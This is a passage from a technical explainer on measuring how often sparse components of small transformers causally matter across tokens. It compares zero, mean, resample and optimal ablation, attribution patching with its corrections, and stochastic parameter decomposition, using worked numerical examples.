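# Measuring the causal importance of sparse features across token distributions in transformers

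## Components, tokens and what "importance" means

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its output from its input. Some researchers in the field split a network into thousands of small parts, called components, and study which tokens (words or fragments of words) each component makes a difference on. They often report the percentage of tokens on which a component matters. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits the weights of a small language model this way and reports that one component in one layer mattered on 99.8% of tokens, while another in the same layer mattered on 16%.

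Read literally, the first figure means that removing the component's contribution at almost any token in the text would change the model's predictions by more than some tolerance. To check the figure or compare it with a percentage from another paper, a reader needs to know what the component is, how the experimenter removed it (setting it to zero differs from setting it to its average), how the change in output was measured, how large a change had to be to count, and which text supplied the tokens. For the 99.8%, the component is a piece of a weight matrix, the output measure is KL divergence (a measure of how much two sets of predictions differ), and the text comes from the Pile, a large public collection for training language models. Bushnaq and colleagues trained a second network to predict, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far the first network needs the component at each token. They counted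 tokens by that score instead of deleting the component at each token in turn, and they state no threshold beside the two figures.

### From tokens to predictions

These numbers come from a transformer, the standard design for language models, with four layers and about 67 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. Bushnaq and colleagues trained it on a subset of the Pile.

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which has 50,277 entries for this model. The model processes up to 512 tokens at a time, and a token's place in that sequence is its position. "On 16% of tokens" means at 16% of the positions in running text. A comma counts every time it occurs, so a component that responds only to a few punctuation marks could still reach a high percentage.

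At each position the model keeps a list of 768 numbers, the residual stream. The list starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector for that vocabulary entry, and every later stage adds something to it. Each layer adds twice, first from attention and then from a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the two steps, for layer $l$ and position $t$, as

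$$x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} = x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}^{(l,h)}, \qquad x_{\text{pre}}^{(l+1,t)} = x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\big(x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)}\big).$$

Each component adds its output to the residual stream, so the stream at any stage is the sum of the embedding and all earlier outputs. One can therefore remove a single term and see what changes.

Attention moves information between positions. Three matrices turn the residual stream at each position into a query, a key and a value. The model takes the dot product of the current position's query with the key at that position and at every earlier one, and softmax turns these dot products into positive weights that sum to one. A fourth matrix writes the weighted average of the values back into the residual stream at the current position. Each layer of the 67-million-parameter model runs six such computations,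 called heads, in parallel. The 99.8% component and the 16% component both belong to the key matrix of layer 1, which is the second layer because numbering starts at 0.

The MLP processes each position separately. One matrix expands the position's 768 numbers into 3,072 hidden units, or neurons, a fixed nonlinear function transforms each one, and a second matrix maps the result back to 768 numbers. Each of the four layers has four attention matrices and two MLP matrices, which makes 24 matrices with about 28 million parameters in total. Nearly all the remaining parameters are in the table that the model uses both to embed tokens at the start and to score candidates for the next token at the end. The scoring gives each vocabulary entry a number called its logit, and another softmax turns the 50,277 logits into probabilities.

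### Measuring a change in the output

Removing a component shifts thousands of probabilities at once, and an experimenter has to reduce these shifts to a single number. There are several methods for doing this, and they give different results.

Logit difference is the logit of one candidate token minus the logit of another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) discusses the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", where the model should prefer "Mary". If the logit for "Mary" is 5 and the logit for "John" is 2, the difference is 3, and "Mary" is about 20 times as likely as "John". If removing a component lowers the logit for "Mary" to 4, the difference falls to 2 and the ratio to about 7. A component that raised both logits equally, because a name should come next, would not change the difference. Heimersheim and Nanda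 trust this measure most when measures conflict, partly because contributions to the residual stream add up almost linearly in the logits. But researchers have to choose the two candidates in advance, which is easy for a designed prompt and hard for millions of tokens of ordinary text.

Cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next in the text. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69. If an ablation (the removal of a component during a run) lowers that probability to 0.25, the loss rises to 1.39. The 67-million-parameter model has an average loss of 2.71 on held-out text, equivalent to giving the right token a probability of about 1 in 15 every time.

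KL divergence compares the whole distribution $p$ before the ablation with the distribution $q$ after it:

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\,\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

Suppose an ablation changes the probabilities in a three-token vocabulary from 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the first token is the one that came next, the cross-entropy loss stays at 0.69, but the KL divergence is $0.5\ln 1 + 0.4\ln 4 + 0.1\ln\tfrac14 \approx 0.42$. KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it is positive whether the ablation made the prediction better or worse. It therefore suits the question of whether a component matters at all, and Bushnaq and colleagues use it throughout their training. However, Heimersheim and Nanda point out that it also registers a lot of variation that may not be of interest.

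The choice of metric can change which tokens look important. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise that token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) replaced GPT-2 XL's MLP outputs at each token position of prompts that test factual recall. In the same experiment, the last token of the subject's name stood out more when they measured the effect by probability than by logit difference.

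### Kinds of sparse component

Many neurons in an MLP respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers learn other components to use in place of neurons. They aim for sparsity, meaning that only a few of these components should be active at any one token.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that rebuilds a vector of activations from a short list of ingredients. In the basic version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, take as their baseline, an activation vector $x$ passes through

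$$z = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

Each entry of $z$ is a latent. The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ determines how strongly the input activates it, and a ReLU sets negative values to zero. The latent then adds its column of the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$, scaled by $z_i$, to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training minimises the squared error $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$ plus a penalty $\lambda\|z\|_1$ that pushes most latents to zero. Gao and colleagues prefer a variant, TopK, that drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest latents. The average number of active latents per token is called L0.

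The reconstruction leaves something out, sometimes a lot. Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations. Replacing those activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions raised the language-modelling loss to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Testing one latent therefore tests part of $\hat{x}$, which only approximates what the model uses.

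A transcoder has the same form but predicts an MLP's output from its input, so it can replace the MLP's computation as well as describe a state. Dunefsky and colleagues studied this per-layer kind. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) defines a cross-layer transcoder as one that reads the input of one MLP and learns jointly with the others to predict contributions to the outputs of all downstream MLPs. *Circuit Tracing* replaces the MLPs of an 18-layer model with a cross-layer transcoder.

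A transcoder can match a model's output without computing it the way the model does. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this on a toy problem with a known solution, where cross-layer transcoders replaced a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step shortcuts that gave the same result. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 public transcoders and found that many active latents in late layers were close copies of single neurons. Only those latents corresponded stably to something in the MLP, while the others varied more between training runs. If a latent is partly the result of chance in training, the share of tokens on which it matters is too.

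Parameter decomposition starts from the weights instead. Bushnaq and colleagues write each weight matrix as a sum of outer products,

$$W \approx \sum_c \vec{U}_c\,\vec{V}_c^{\top}.$$

Each term is a rank-one subcomponent. Given an input $x$, it reads the number $\vec{V}_c\cdot x$ and writes that multiple of $\vec{U}_c$. With $\vec{V}=(1,0)$, $\vec{U}=(0,2)$ and $x=(3,5)$, the subcomponent reads 3 and writes $(0,6)$. A remainder matrix, which training keeps small, holds whatever the subcomponents don't capture. The subcomponents and the remainder add up exactly to the original matrix, and the network's nonlinear functions are unchanged, so the decomposition does not replace the network with an approximation.

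Decomposing the same network with different random seeds can produce different subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with other seeds and matched each subcomponent to its closest counterpart in another run. The average cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones) was 0.48 for the writing vectors and 0.52 for the reading vectors. Transcoders trained in the usual way reached 0.81. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much weight to give these results, since a network may have many equally faithful decompositions.

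Each layer of the 67-million-parameter model was allotted 9,728 subcomponents: 512 each for the query and key matrices, 1,024 each for the value and output matrices, and 3,072 and 3,584 for the two MLP matrices. Of the 38,912 in total, most were unused after training. A subcomponent counts as alive if its average importance over the text exceeds one in a million. By this measure 9,972 were alive, with considerable differences between layers.

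| Layer | Alive subcomponents | Average number with importance above 0 at one position |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| 1 | 848 | 18.9 |
| 2 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| 3 | 3,472 | 92.0 |
| All | 9,972 | 205.0 |

So about 2% of the alive subcomponents are in use at a typical position. Keeping only those at each position raises the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, equivalent to lowering the probability of the right token from about 1 in 15 to about 1 in 19. The selected subcomponents therefore account for much of the prediction, but not all of it. Layer 1, which contains the two key components, is the sparsest of the four layers, and only 48 of the 512 subcomponents in its key matrix are alive.

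### Active, important, and often important

A component is active when the current input engages it. A latent's activation is its value $z_i$, which is exactly zero on most tokens for most latents. Bushnaq and colleagues define a rank-one subcomponent's activation as $\|\vec{U}_c\|\,(\vec{V}_c\cdot x)$. This dot product is almost never exactly zero, so the subcomponent has no natural "off" state, which is one reason to score its importance separately.

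A component is important if the output depends on it, so a component can be active without being important. For example, removing a component that adds 1 to every logit would not change any probabilities, because softmax depends only on differences between logits. In real models, later parts of the network may suppress what an earlier component wrote. Whether an inactive latent can matter depends on the intervention. Deleting a latent that is already at zero changes nothing, but replacing its value with its average over the text may well change the output.

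Removing a component at one position can affect the model's predictions at later positions. For instance, a key at a comma influences every later token whose query attends to that comma. A statement that a key component matters "on commas" therefore means that the model needs the component at commas, though the predictions that get worse without it may be many words later.

The measures above apply to a single token. Over a body of text, activation density is the share of tokens on which a component is active, and importance frequency is the share on which its importance exceeds the threshold. Both differ from average importance. For example, if removing one component produces a KL divergence of 0.01 at each of 1,000 tokens, and removing another produces a divergence of 1 at ten of those tokens and 0 at the rest, both components have an average importance of 0.01. With a threshold of 0.005,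 the first has an importance frequency of 100% and the second 1%. Raising the threshold to 0.1 reduces the first to 0% and leaves the second at 1%.

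## Removing or replacing a component at one token

To test whether a component matters at one token, an experimenter runs the model twice on the same text. In the first run, the clean forward pass, the experimenter records the component's activation at that token and the model's predictions. In the second, the experimenter replaces that activation with another value, and all later layers compute from the altered residual stream. The difference between the two sets of predictions is the component's effect at that token.

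Suppose a latent has activation 3 at the word "Paris" and its decoder column has length 1. Setting the activation to 0 moves the residual stream at "Paris" by 3 along that column. The latent keeps its values at all other tokens, and nothing in earlier layers changes. The altered stream changes the outputs of later attention heads and MLPs, some of which may compensate for part of the loss. The measured effect therefore includes these later changes as well as the latent's direct contribution to the logits.

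Let $a_{c,t}(x)$ be the activation of component $c$ at token $t$ of text $x$, and let $p(x)$ be the clean predictions. If the experimenter overwrites the activation with a value $v$ and measures the change by KL divergence, the effect is

$$E_{c,t}(x;v) = D\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x \mid a_{c,t}\leftarrow v)\big).$$

The change can also affect later positions, so a full description includes which positions $D$ covers. If the effect is measured with a logit difference or a loss instead of $D$, it is the value after the intervention minus the value before, and it can be negative.

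The common methods all use this formula and differ only in $v$.

| Method | Replacement value $v$ | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | $0$ | Does the model need this contribution at all? |
| Mean ablation | $\mathbb{E}_{x',t'}[a_{c,t'}(x')]$, the average over a body of text | Does it need the contribution's departure from its average? |
| Resample ablation | $a_{c,t'}(x')$ for a random token of a random text, with effects averaged over draws | Does it matter that the value came from this text? |
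| Optimal ablation | $\arg\min_a \mathbb{E}_{x}[E_{c,t}(x;a)]$, the constant that does least damage on average | How well could the model do if this value never varied? |
| Patching | $a_{c,t}(x')$ for a chosen contrasting prompt $x'$ | Does the component carry the difference between the two prompts? |

Zero is the ordinary "off" value for a latent. Zero-ablating a rank-one subcomponent is equivalent to deleting that piece of the weight matrix at one token. But an attention head almost never outputs exactly zero in normal use, so zeroing it gives later layers inputs unlike those they were trained on.

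Patching needs a suitable pair of prompts. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2025) uses the pair "The teacher" and "The teachers", and measures the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". A latent that tracks whether the noun is plural has different values on the two prompts, and swapping its value can shift the model's prediction towards the other verb. A latent that responds to any noun may have the same value on both, in which case patching it changes nothing, even if the model's output depends on it. Ordinary text doesn't come with a contrasting version, so patching is poorly suited to measuring how often a latent matters across millions of tokens.

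### A constant latent and a rare one

The choice of baseline can determine whether a component seems important on every token or hardly important at all. Suppose latent A is 4.9 on half of all tokens and 5.1 on the other half. Latent B, in the same layer, is 10 on 1% of tokens and 0 on the rest, so its mean is 0.1. The table shows how far each ablation moves each latent.

| Ablation | Latent A, every token | Latent B, the 1% where it is active | Latent B, the other 99% |
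|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 4.9 or 5.1 | 10 | 0 |
| Mean | 0.1 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| Resample, average over draws | 0.1 | 9.9 | 0.1 |

If we assume for simplicity that the output changes in proportion to these distances, and count a latent as important at a token when the distance exceeds 1, then A has an importance frequency of 100% under zero ablation and 0% under mean ablation. B has a frequency of 1% under both. If the threshold is 0.05 instead, A has a frequency of 100% under both methods, while B goes from 1% under zero ablation to 100% under mean ablation. B's frequency rises because mean ablation sets it to 0.1, a value it never takes in practice, which changes the output at every token where B was inactive.

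Resampling has the same averages as mean ablation here, but the individual draws differ. At a token where B is inactive, 99 draws in 100 leave it at 0 and one switches it fully on. An experimenter who takes a single draw per token and uses the threshold of 1 would find B important on about 2% of tokens. The draw turned B off at about half of these tokens and on at the other half.

These figures are all correct. Latent A behaves like a bias, a fixed amount that later layers may well depend on but that carries very little information about the current token. Latent A could be deleted with almost no loss if 5 times its decoder column were added to the autoencoder's bias. Whether A is "important on every token" depends on whether "important" means necessary for the network to function or used by the network to distinguish tokens.

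### The replacement that does least damage

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argued that most ablations measure two kinds of damage at once. Deletion removes the information that the component carried about the input. Spoofing inserts wrong information, which makes the model treat the input as a different one or puts the model into a state that never occurred in training.

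They illustrate the difference with a model that relies entirely on one component to tell two inputs apart. Its output probabilities are (1, 0) for one input and (0, 1) for the other. If the component's information disappeared, a sensible output would be (0.5, 0.5), which has a KL divergence of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ from the original. If the experimenter instead inserts the component's value from the other input, the model puts all its probability on the wrong label and the divergence is infinite.

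Li and Janson want to know how well the model could have done without the component, so they replace its output with a value that carries no information about the current input, chosen to minimize average loss. They only need to consider constants. A random value drawn independently of the input has an average loss equal to a weighted average of the losses of the constants it might take, which cannot be lower than the loss of the best constant. No formula gives that constant, so they start from the component's mean output and improve it by gradient descent.

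Li and Janson tested optimal ablation on GPT-2 small with prompts like the earlier one about John and Mary at the store, ablating each of the 156 attention heads and MLPs in turn. For the median component, the loss from optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss from zero ablation, 17.7% of that from resampling and 33.0% of that from mean ablation. They conclude that spoofing accounts for most of the loss that the older methods measure.

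Optimal ablation has the lowest loss by definition, so those ratios show how much the baseline matters but don't by themselves show that the new ranking of components is better. A comparison with patching, in which Li and Janson replaced the names in each prompt with other names, provides more useful evidence. The ranking from optimal ablation had a correlation of 0.907 with the ranking from patching, compared with 0.828 for resample ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation. This supports optimal ablation if one trusts the patching result, which seems reasonable on a task where contrasting prompts are easy to construct.

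A second experiment tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL, where the usual procedure adds noise to the tokens that name the subject and then checks which components can restore the right answer. Li and Janson replaced the noise with an optimal constant. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token then recovered 42.6% of the probability of the right answer, whereas windows of five layers recovered at most 20.2% with noise. For windows centred on layers 15 to 23, in the middle of the network, average recovery fell from 7.0% with noise to 1.7% with the constant. The noise method therefore gave small effects to many layers that appear to do very little, which is a problem for any count that uses a low threshold.

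Optimal ablation is of limited use for measuring importance frequencies, however, because it minimises the average loss over a body of text and guarantees nothing at an individual token. Replacing latent B with 0 leaves it unchanged on 99% of tokens, while any other constant changes it on all of those tokens. The best constant depends on the network. If the increase in loss grows with the square of the distance between B's original value and its replacement, the best constant is B's mean, 0.1; if it grows in proportion to the distance, the best constant is 0. Li and Janson show that optimal ablation reduces to mean ablation when later computation is linear in the component, the loss is squared error and a further independence condition holds. Latent A again has almost no importance by this measure, because a constant of about 5 replaces it almost perfectly.

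Li and Janson also note that some components may always give the model strong information about the input, in which case no constant is neutral. The trained constants could also activate mechanisms that the model doesn't normally use for the task, although they think this is unlikely when the task is complex.

Zeroing a component or replacing it with its mean requires care at some positions. When Li and Janson zero a component, they leave it unchanged at the padding token that starts each prompt, because attention heads may attend to that token by default when no other token gives a strong signal. When they compute a separate mean for each position, they pool the late positions, because otherwise the mean at the end of the longest prompt would be that prompt's own value.

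### When zero and mean ablation disagree

The choice of baseline can also change which component appears responsible for an effect. An informal experiment from 2026 tested which attention head drives a layer 12 latent in Gemma-2-2B that responds when a word or phrase occurs for the second time. Setting the output of head 3 to zero cut the latent's activation by 57%, compared with 19% for head 0 and 12% for head 6, which would normally be good evidence that head 3 drives the latent. But setting head 3 to its mean output raised the activation by 7%. Under mean ablation, no head changed the activation by more than about 14%, and the largest change came from head 2, which had almost no effect under zero ablation.

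A likely explanation is that later computation depends on the constant part of head 3's output, much as it might depend on latent A. The mean-ablation result is also consistent with many heads each contributing a little, or with several being able to replace one another, which ablating one head at a time cannot detect. The experimenter measured the size of the disagreement between the two methods in one run on one layer, with artificial sequences, and did not try resampling. The methods agreed in another case, where ablating head 6 reduced a different latent by about 30% under both.

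In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) use such disagreements as a measurement. They distinguish a component that carries content, so that the wrong content leads to a wrong answer, from one whose output later layers need only in some form. Their method, Interchange-Group Sobol Decomposition, is named after the Sobol indices used in statistics to divide up the variance of an output. It overwrites the output of a whole attention layer or MLP at the last token of a prompt, once with zero and once with the same layer's output on a donor prompt. They pick the donor from the ten prompts most similar to the original in how strongly the model prefers the right answer and in how much each layer contributes to that preference.

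If $Y$ is the logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one, the two indices and their difference are

$$ST_{\text{swap}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(Y-Y_{\text{swap}})^2]}{2\,\text{Var}(Y)}, \qquad ST_{\text{zero}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(Y-Y_{\text{zero}})^2]}{2\,\text{Var}(Y)}, \qquad \delta = ST_{\text{swap}} - ST_{\text{zero}}.$$

A positive $\delta$ means that wrong content does more harm than no content. Suppose $Y$ changes in proportion to the latent's activation and the donors are random. Then the mean squared change in $Y$ is proportional to twice the activation's variance for a swap, and to the variance plus the squared mean for zeroing. These values are 0.02 and 25.01 for latent A, so $\delta$ is strongly negative, and 1.98 and 1.00 for latent B, so $\delta$ is positive.

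In GPT-2 small, Guo and colleagues found a large positive $\delta$ for the first MLP on prompts that test factual recall. Zero ablation ranked this MLP 9th of 24 layers (counting attention and MLP layers separately), and two other standard scores ranked it 11th and 13th. The swap index ranked it 1st, and its swap index was 2.31 times its zero index. In one case, they replaced the MLP's output on the prompt "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" with its output from "Cologne Carnival can be found in", and the right answer, "Yahoo", fell from 1st to 95th among the model's predictions.

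Guo and colleagues also varied what the two prompts had in common to find out which content the MLP carries. The swap index was 0.214 when both subject and relation differed and 0.172 when the prompts shared a subject, but only 0.081 when they shared a relation (two prompts about citizenship, for example). The first MLP therefore seems to carry mostly the relation rather than the subject. On the Mary-and-John task, where the answer is a name from the prompt, its $\delta$ is negative. They therefore describe carrying content as a role a component has in a given task with given donors, not as a permanent property.

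Guo and colleagues repeated the comparison with mean ablation instead of zero ablation, and the difference was again positive, at 0.067. This check is weaker than it looks because, in the linear case with random donors, a swap always gives exactly twice the index of mean ablation, so the difference is positive whatever the component does. The check still has some value, since matched donors should make swaps milder. A pruning test provides better support. When they kept only the two layers that the swap index ranked highest and zeroed the other 22, the model still got 70.0% of the answers right, compared with 57.4% when they kept the top two from zero ablation. These results are for whole layers at the last token of short prompts, and nobody has yet shown that the same split works for sparse components across ordinary text.

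### Estimating millions of effects from gradients

Exact measurement takes a separate forward pass for each component at each token. The 67-million-parameter model from the previous section has 9,972 alive subcomponents and up to 512 positions, so testing them all on one full-length sequence would take about 5.1 million passes. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) gives a figure of 2.7 billion passes for the neurons of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on one 1,024-token prompt.

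Sparse autoencoders reduce the number of forward passes needed for zero ablation, because zeroing a latent that is already at zero changes nothing. With 20 active latents per token, 512 tokens require about 10,000 passes instead of millions. Mean ablation lacks this advantage because it also changes inactive latents.

The standard shortcut is attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022. It treats the output measure $m$ as a straight line around the clean activation:

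$$\hat{I}_{c,t} = (v - a_{c,t})\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_{c,t}}.$$

If an activation is 3 and a small increase in it raises the logit difference by 0.2 times that increase, the estimated effect of zero ablation is $-3 \times 0.2 = -0.6$. One backward pass computes the derivative for every component at every token, so estimating all the effects for a pair of prompts takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

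KL divergence from the clean predictions is unsuitable as the output measure for this shortcut. It has its minimum of zero at the clean activation, so its slope there is zero and the formula would give every component an effect of zero. Researchers use a logit difference, a log-probability or a loss instead. The choice of baseline matters as much as it does with exact ablation. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) shows that the baseline affects only part of a latent's attribution. The other part depends on how the latent's activation varies together with the gradient, and it is the same for zero and mean ablation.

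Attention provides a clear case in which the straight line fails. Suppose a head chooses between two tokens, and the dot product of query and key is 10 higher for one of them. Softmax gives that token a weight of $1/(1+e^{-10}) \approx 0.99995$. Suppose also that the logit difference at the output is 4 times this weight, and that replacing the token's key makes the two dot products equal. The weight drops to 0.5 and the logit difference from 4.0 to 2.0, an effect of −2.0. But the weight has almost stopped responding to small changes, and its slope at the clean value is only 0.000045. Attribution patching therefore gives

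$$4 \times 0.000045 \times (-10) \approx -0.002,$$

which is about 1,100 times too small. If the key had this effect at most tokens, the shortcut would miss it at most tokens, and a component that matters nearly everywhere would appear to matter nowhere.

Integrated gradients deals with this by measuring the slope at several points between the old value and the new one. Marks and colleagues use $N=10$ points:

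$$\hat{I}^{\,\text{ig}}_{c,t} = (v-a_{c,t})\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_{c,t}}\bigg|_{\frac{k}{N}a_{c,t} + \left(1-\frac{k}{N}\right)v}.$$

In the attention example, the points lie at differences of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The average slope of the weight is 0.062, and the estimate becomes −2.5, which is too large in magnitude by a quarter but of the right order. This method requires more computation because components that feed into one another need separate passes.

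Marks and colleagues found the simple formula accurate for most sparse latents in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, two small language models, but it underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream, so they used integrated gradients. They patched when they had contrasting prompts and used zero ablation when they had single texts. To test whether the selected latents were sufficient on their own, they set components to position-specific means.

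### Repairing attribution patching

Kramár and colleagues built AtP\* in 2024 to fix two kinds of error that make attribution patching miss components with large effects. One occurs when attention is saturated, as in the example. To estimate the effect of a query or key, AtP\* recomputes the softmax exactly with the new value and uses the straight-line estimate only for the later steps. In the example, the attention weight changes by −0.5 and the rest of the computation is linear, so the estimate is exactly −2.0. Making this correction for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

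The other error occurs when a component affects the output along two routes that nearly cancel. Suppose it adds 1.00 to the logit difference directly and a later layer subtracts 0.90 in response, for a total effect of 0.10. If the gradient overstates the later layer's response by 11%, the estimate is $1.00 - 0.999 = 0.001$, a hundredth of the true value. AtP\* sets the gradient through one layer to zero and recalculates the estimates, repeats this for each layer, and averages the absolute values. Blocking the layer that subtracts 0.90 gives an estimate of 1.00, which raises the average enough to make the component detectable. The method needs one backward pass per layer.

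Kramár and colleagues tested these methods on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. They found that the fix for cancelling effects helped less over many prompts than on single ones, because cancellation varies by prompt and tends to average out. An importance frequency doesn't benefit from this, because it counts each token separately before any averaging.

They also used the estimates only to decide which components to patch exactly, starting with the largest estimates. Exact patching corrects overestimates, but a component whose effect is badly underestimated may never be patched. To limit that risk, they patched random groups of the remaining components and calculated how large any missed effect could be. They ranked components by average effect over prompts, and they point out that a component with a strong effect on a single prompt, such as one that responds to one particular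 name, would rank low. Measuring how often each component has a strong effect would identify such a component as rare but important.

Researchers still use attribution patching for the first pass and exact patching for a short list, as described in *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026), but the correction between these steps has changed. Zhang and Wang found that most of attribution patching's error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the patch, and very little from the curvature of the component's own activation function. Across three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Using local curvature to correct the estimates for neurons produced errors of over 750%, which was worse than making no correction.

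They therefore add the next term of the Taylor series, computed through the whole network:

$$\hat{I}^{\,(2)} = \delta\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a} + \frac{1}{2}\,\delta^2\,\frac{\partial^2 m}{\partial a^2}, \qquad \delta = v - a.$$

The estimate is unreliable when the ratio of the second term's size to the first's is around 1 or above. In the attention example the ratio is about 5, so this check would correctly flag the key. A single correction hardly helps there, moving the estimate only from −0.002 to −0.011. Dividing the change into five steps and correcting at each one gives −1.8, close to the true −2.0. On Llama-3.1-8B, Zhang and Wang report that five steps reduced the error by up to 82%. They have not yet measured how much curvature the encoder of a sparse autoencoder adds, so the figures may not carry over to latents.

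*RelP* (2025) instead changes the backward pass, replacing the gradients with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, a set of rules for distributing a model's output back over its parts. It uses about as much compute as attribution patching.

The newest correction comes from Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*. They noticed that the errors of many components have the same sign on a given prompt, so they patch a small sample of components exactly, take the median error, and shift all the unmeasured estimates by that amount. They use the remaining budget for exact patches of the components with the largest estimates. With 256 exact measurements per layer on the neurons of Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time for exact patches alone.

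Errors also recur from prompt to prompt. For attention heads on factual prompts, Zhang and colleagues learned each head's typical error from earlier prompts and reduced the error in its estimated average effect by 75% to 79%, without any exact measurements on the new prompts. This correction is better suited to ranking components by average effect than to measuring how often they matter, because correcting an average doesn't reveal on how many tokens the effect crossed a threshold. The shift within a prompt moves thousands of estimates together, so if many of them lie just below the threshold, a small error in the shift could make all of those components count as important at once.

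## Learning an importance score for every component and token

The methods above measure components that already exist. Parameter decomposition has to find the components and their importance together, because it looks for a way to split the weights into pieces so that the model needs only a few of them at any one token. The pieces and their importance change at every training step. In the decomposition of the 67-million-parameter model, one step covers 64 sequences of 512 tokens and 38,912 subcomponents. Ablating each subcomponent separately at each position would take about 1.3 billion forward passes per step, and training runs for 400,000 steps.

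Ablating subcomponents one at a time would also miss the effects of removing several together. Twenty subcomponents at one token can be removed in over a million combinations, and each further subcomponent doubles the number. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) called exact measurement "infeasibly expensive" for this reason and used gradients instead. Successor methods train a second network to predict which subcomponents the model does not need.

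### A preset number of components

Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), developed by Braun and colleagues, splits the vector of all a network's weights into components of the same length that add up to the original. For example, a network may store the fact that the sky is blue across many neurons in several layers, but they expect the fact to correspond to one direction in the space of all weights. Removing that direction should not change the network's behavior on inputs that don't use the fact.

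At each training step, APD estimates every component's effect from gradients, using the same linear approximation as attribution patching. It keeps the components with the largest estimates, runs the network on their sum alone, and trains those components to reproduce the original output. Researchers have to choose in advance how many components to keep per batch. One of the test models receives five input features, each present 5% of the time, so an average input needs 0.25 components and a batch of 1,000 needs about 250. The experimenters could calculate this only because they generated the data, and nobody knows the corresponding number for a language model.

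The importance frequencies of all components add up to the average number in use per input. Presetting that number therefore also fixes their sum before training starts, although researchers would like to measure it.

Gradient errors do more harm during training than in a single measurement, because if the estimate picks the wrong component, training then adjusts that component to perform the computation. APD also needs one backward pass per output dimension, which would be 50,277 passes for a model with that many logits.

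### One training step

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) dropped both the preset number and the gradient estimates. The method, SPD, splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents and gives each one a causal importance $g$ between 0 and 1 on each input. A score of 0 means that partly or fully removing the subcomponent leaves the output unchanged, and a score of 1 means that removing any of it changes the output.

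A training step begins with a run of the original model on a batch of inputs, which supplies the correct outputs and the vector $a$ that enters each matrix. For each subcomponent $c$, a very small network $\gamma_c$, usually with 16 hidden neurons, receives the number that the subcomponent reads from $a$ and predicts its importance:

$$g_c = \text{clamp}\big(\gamma_c(\vec{V}_c\cdot a),\,0,\,1\big).$$

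This predictor is the causal importance function. The method then draws a random number $r_c$ for each subcomponent, uniformly between 0 and 1, and computes a mask, the fraction of the subcomponent that stays in place:

$$m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c, \qquad W' = \sum_c m_c\,\vec{U}_c\,\vec{V}_c^{\top}.$$

With $g=0.2$ and $r=0.5$, the mask is $0.2 + 0.8\times0.5 = 0.6$, so a subcomponent that would write $(0,6)$ without the mask writes $(0,3.6)$. The importance $g$ is the lowest value the mask can take.

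| Importance $g$ | Mask at $r=0$ | Mask at $r=0.5$ | Mask at $r=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.975 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The model runs again with the masked matrices $W'$ in place of the originals, and a reconstruction loss compares the two outputs, by KL divergence for a language model or squared error for the toy models. Because masking everything at once gives a noisy signal, SPD adds a comparison in which it masks only one layer's matrix at a time. The full loss is

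$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{weights}} + \beta_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{all masked}} + \beta_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{one masked}} + \beta_3\sum_c |g_c|^p,$$

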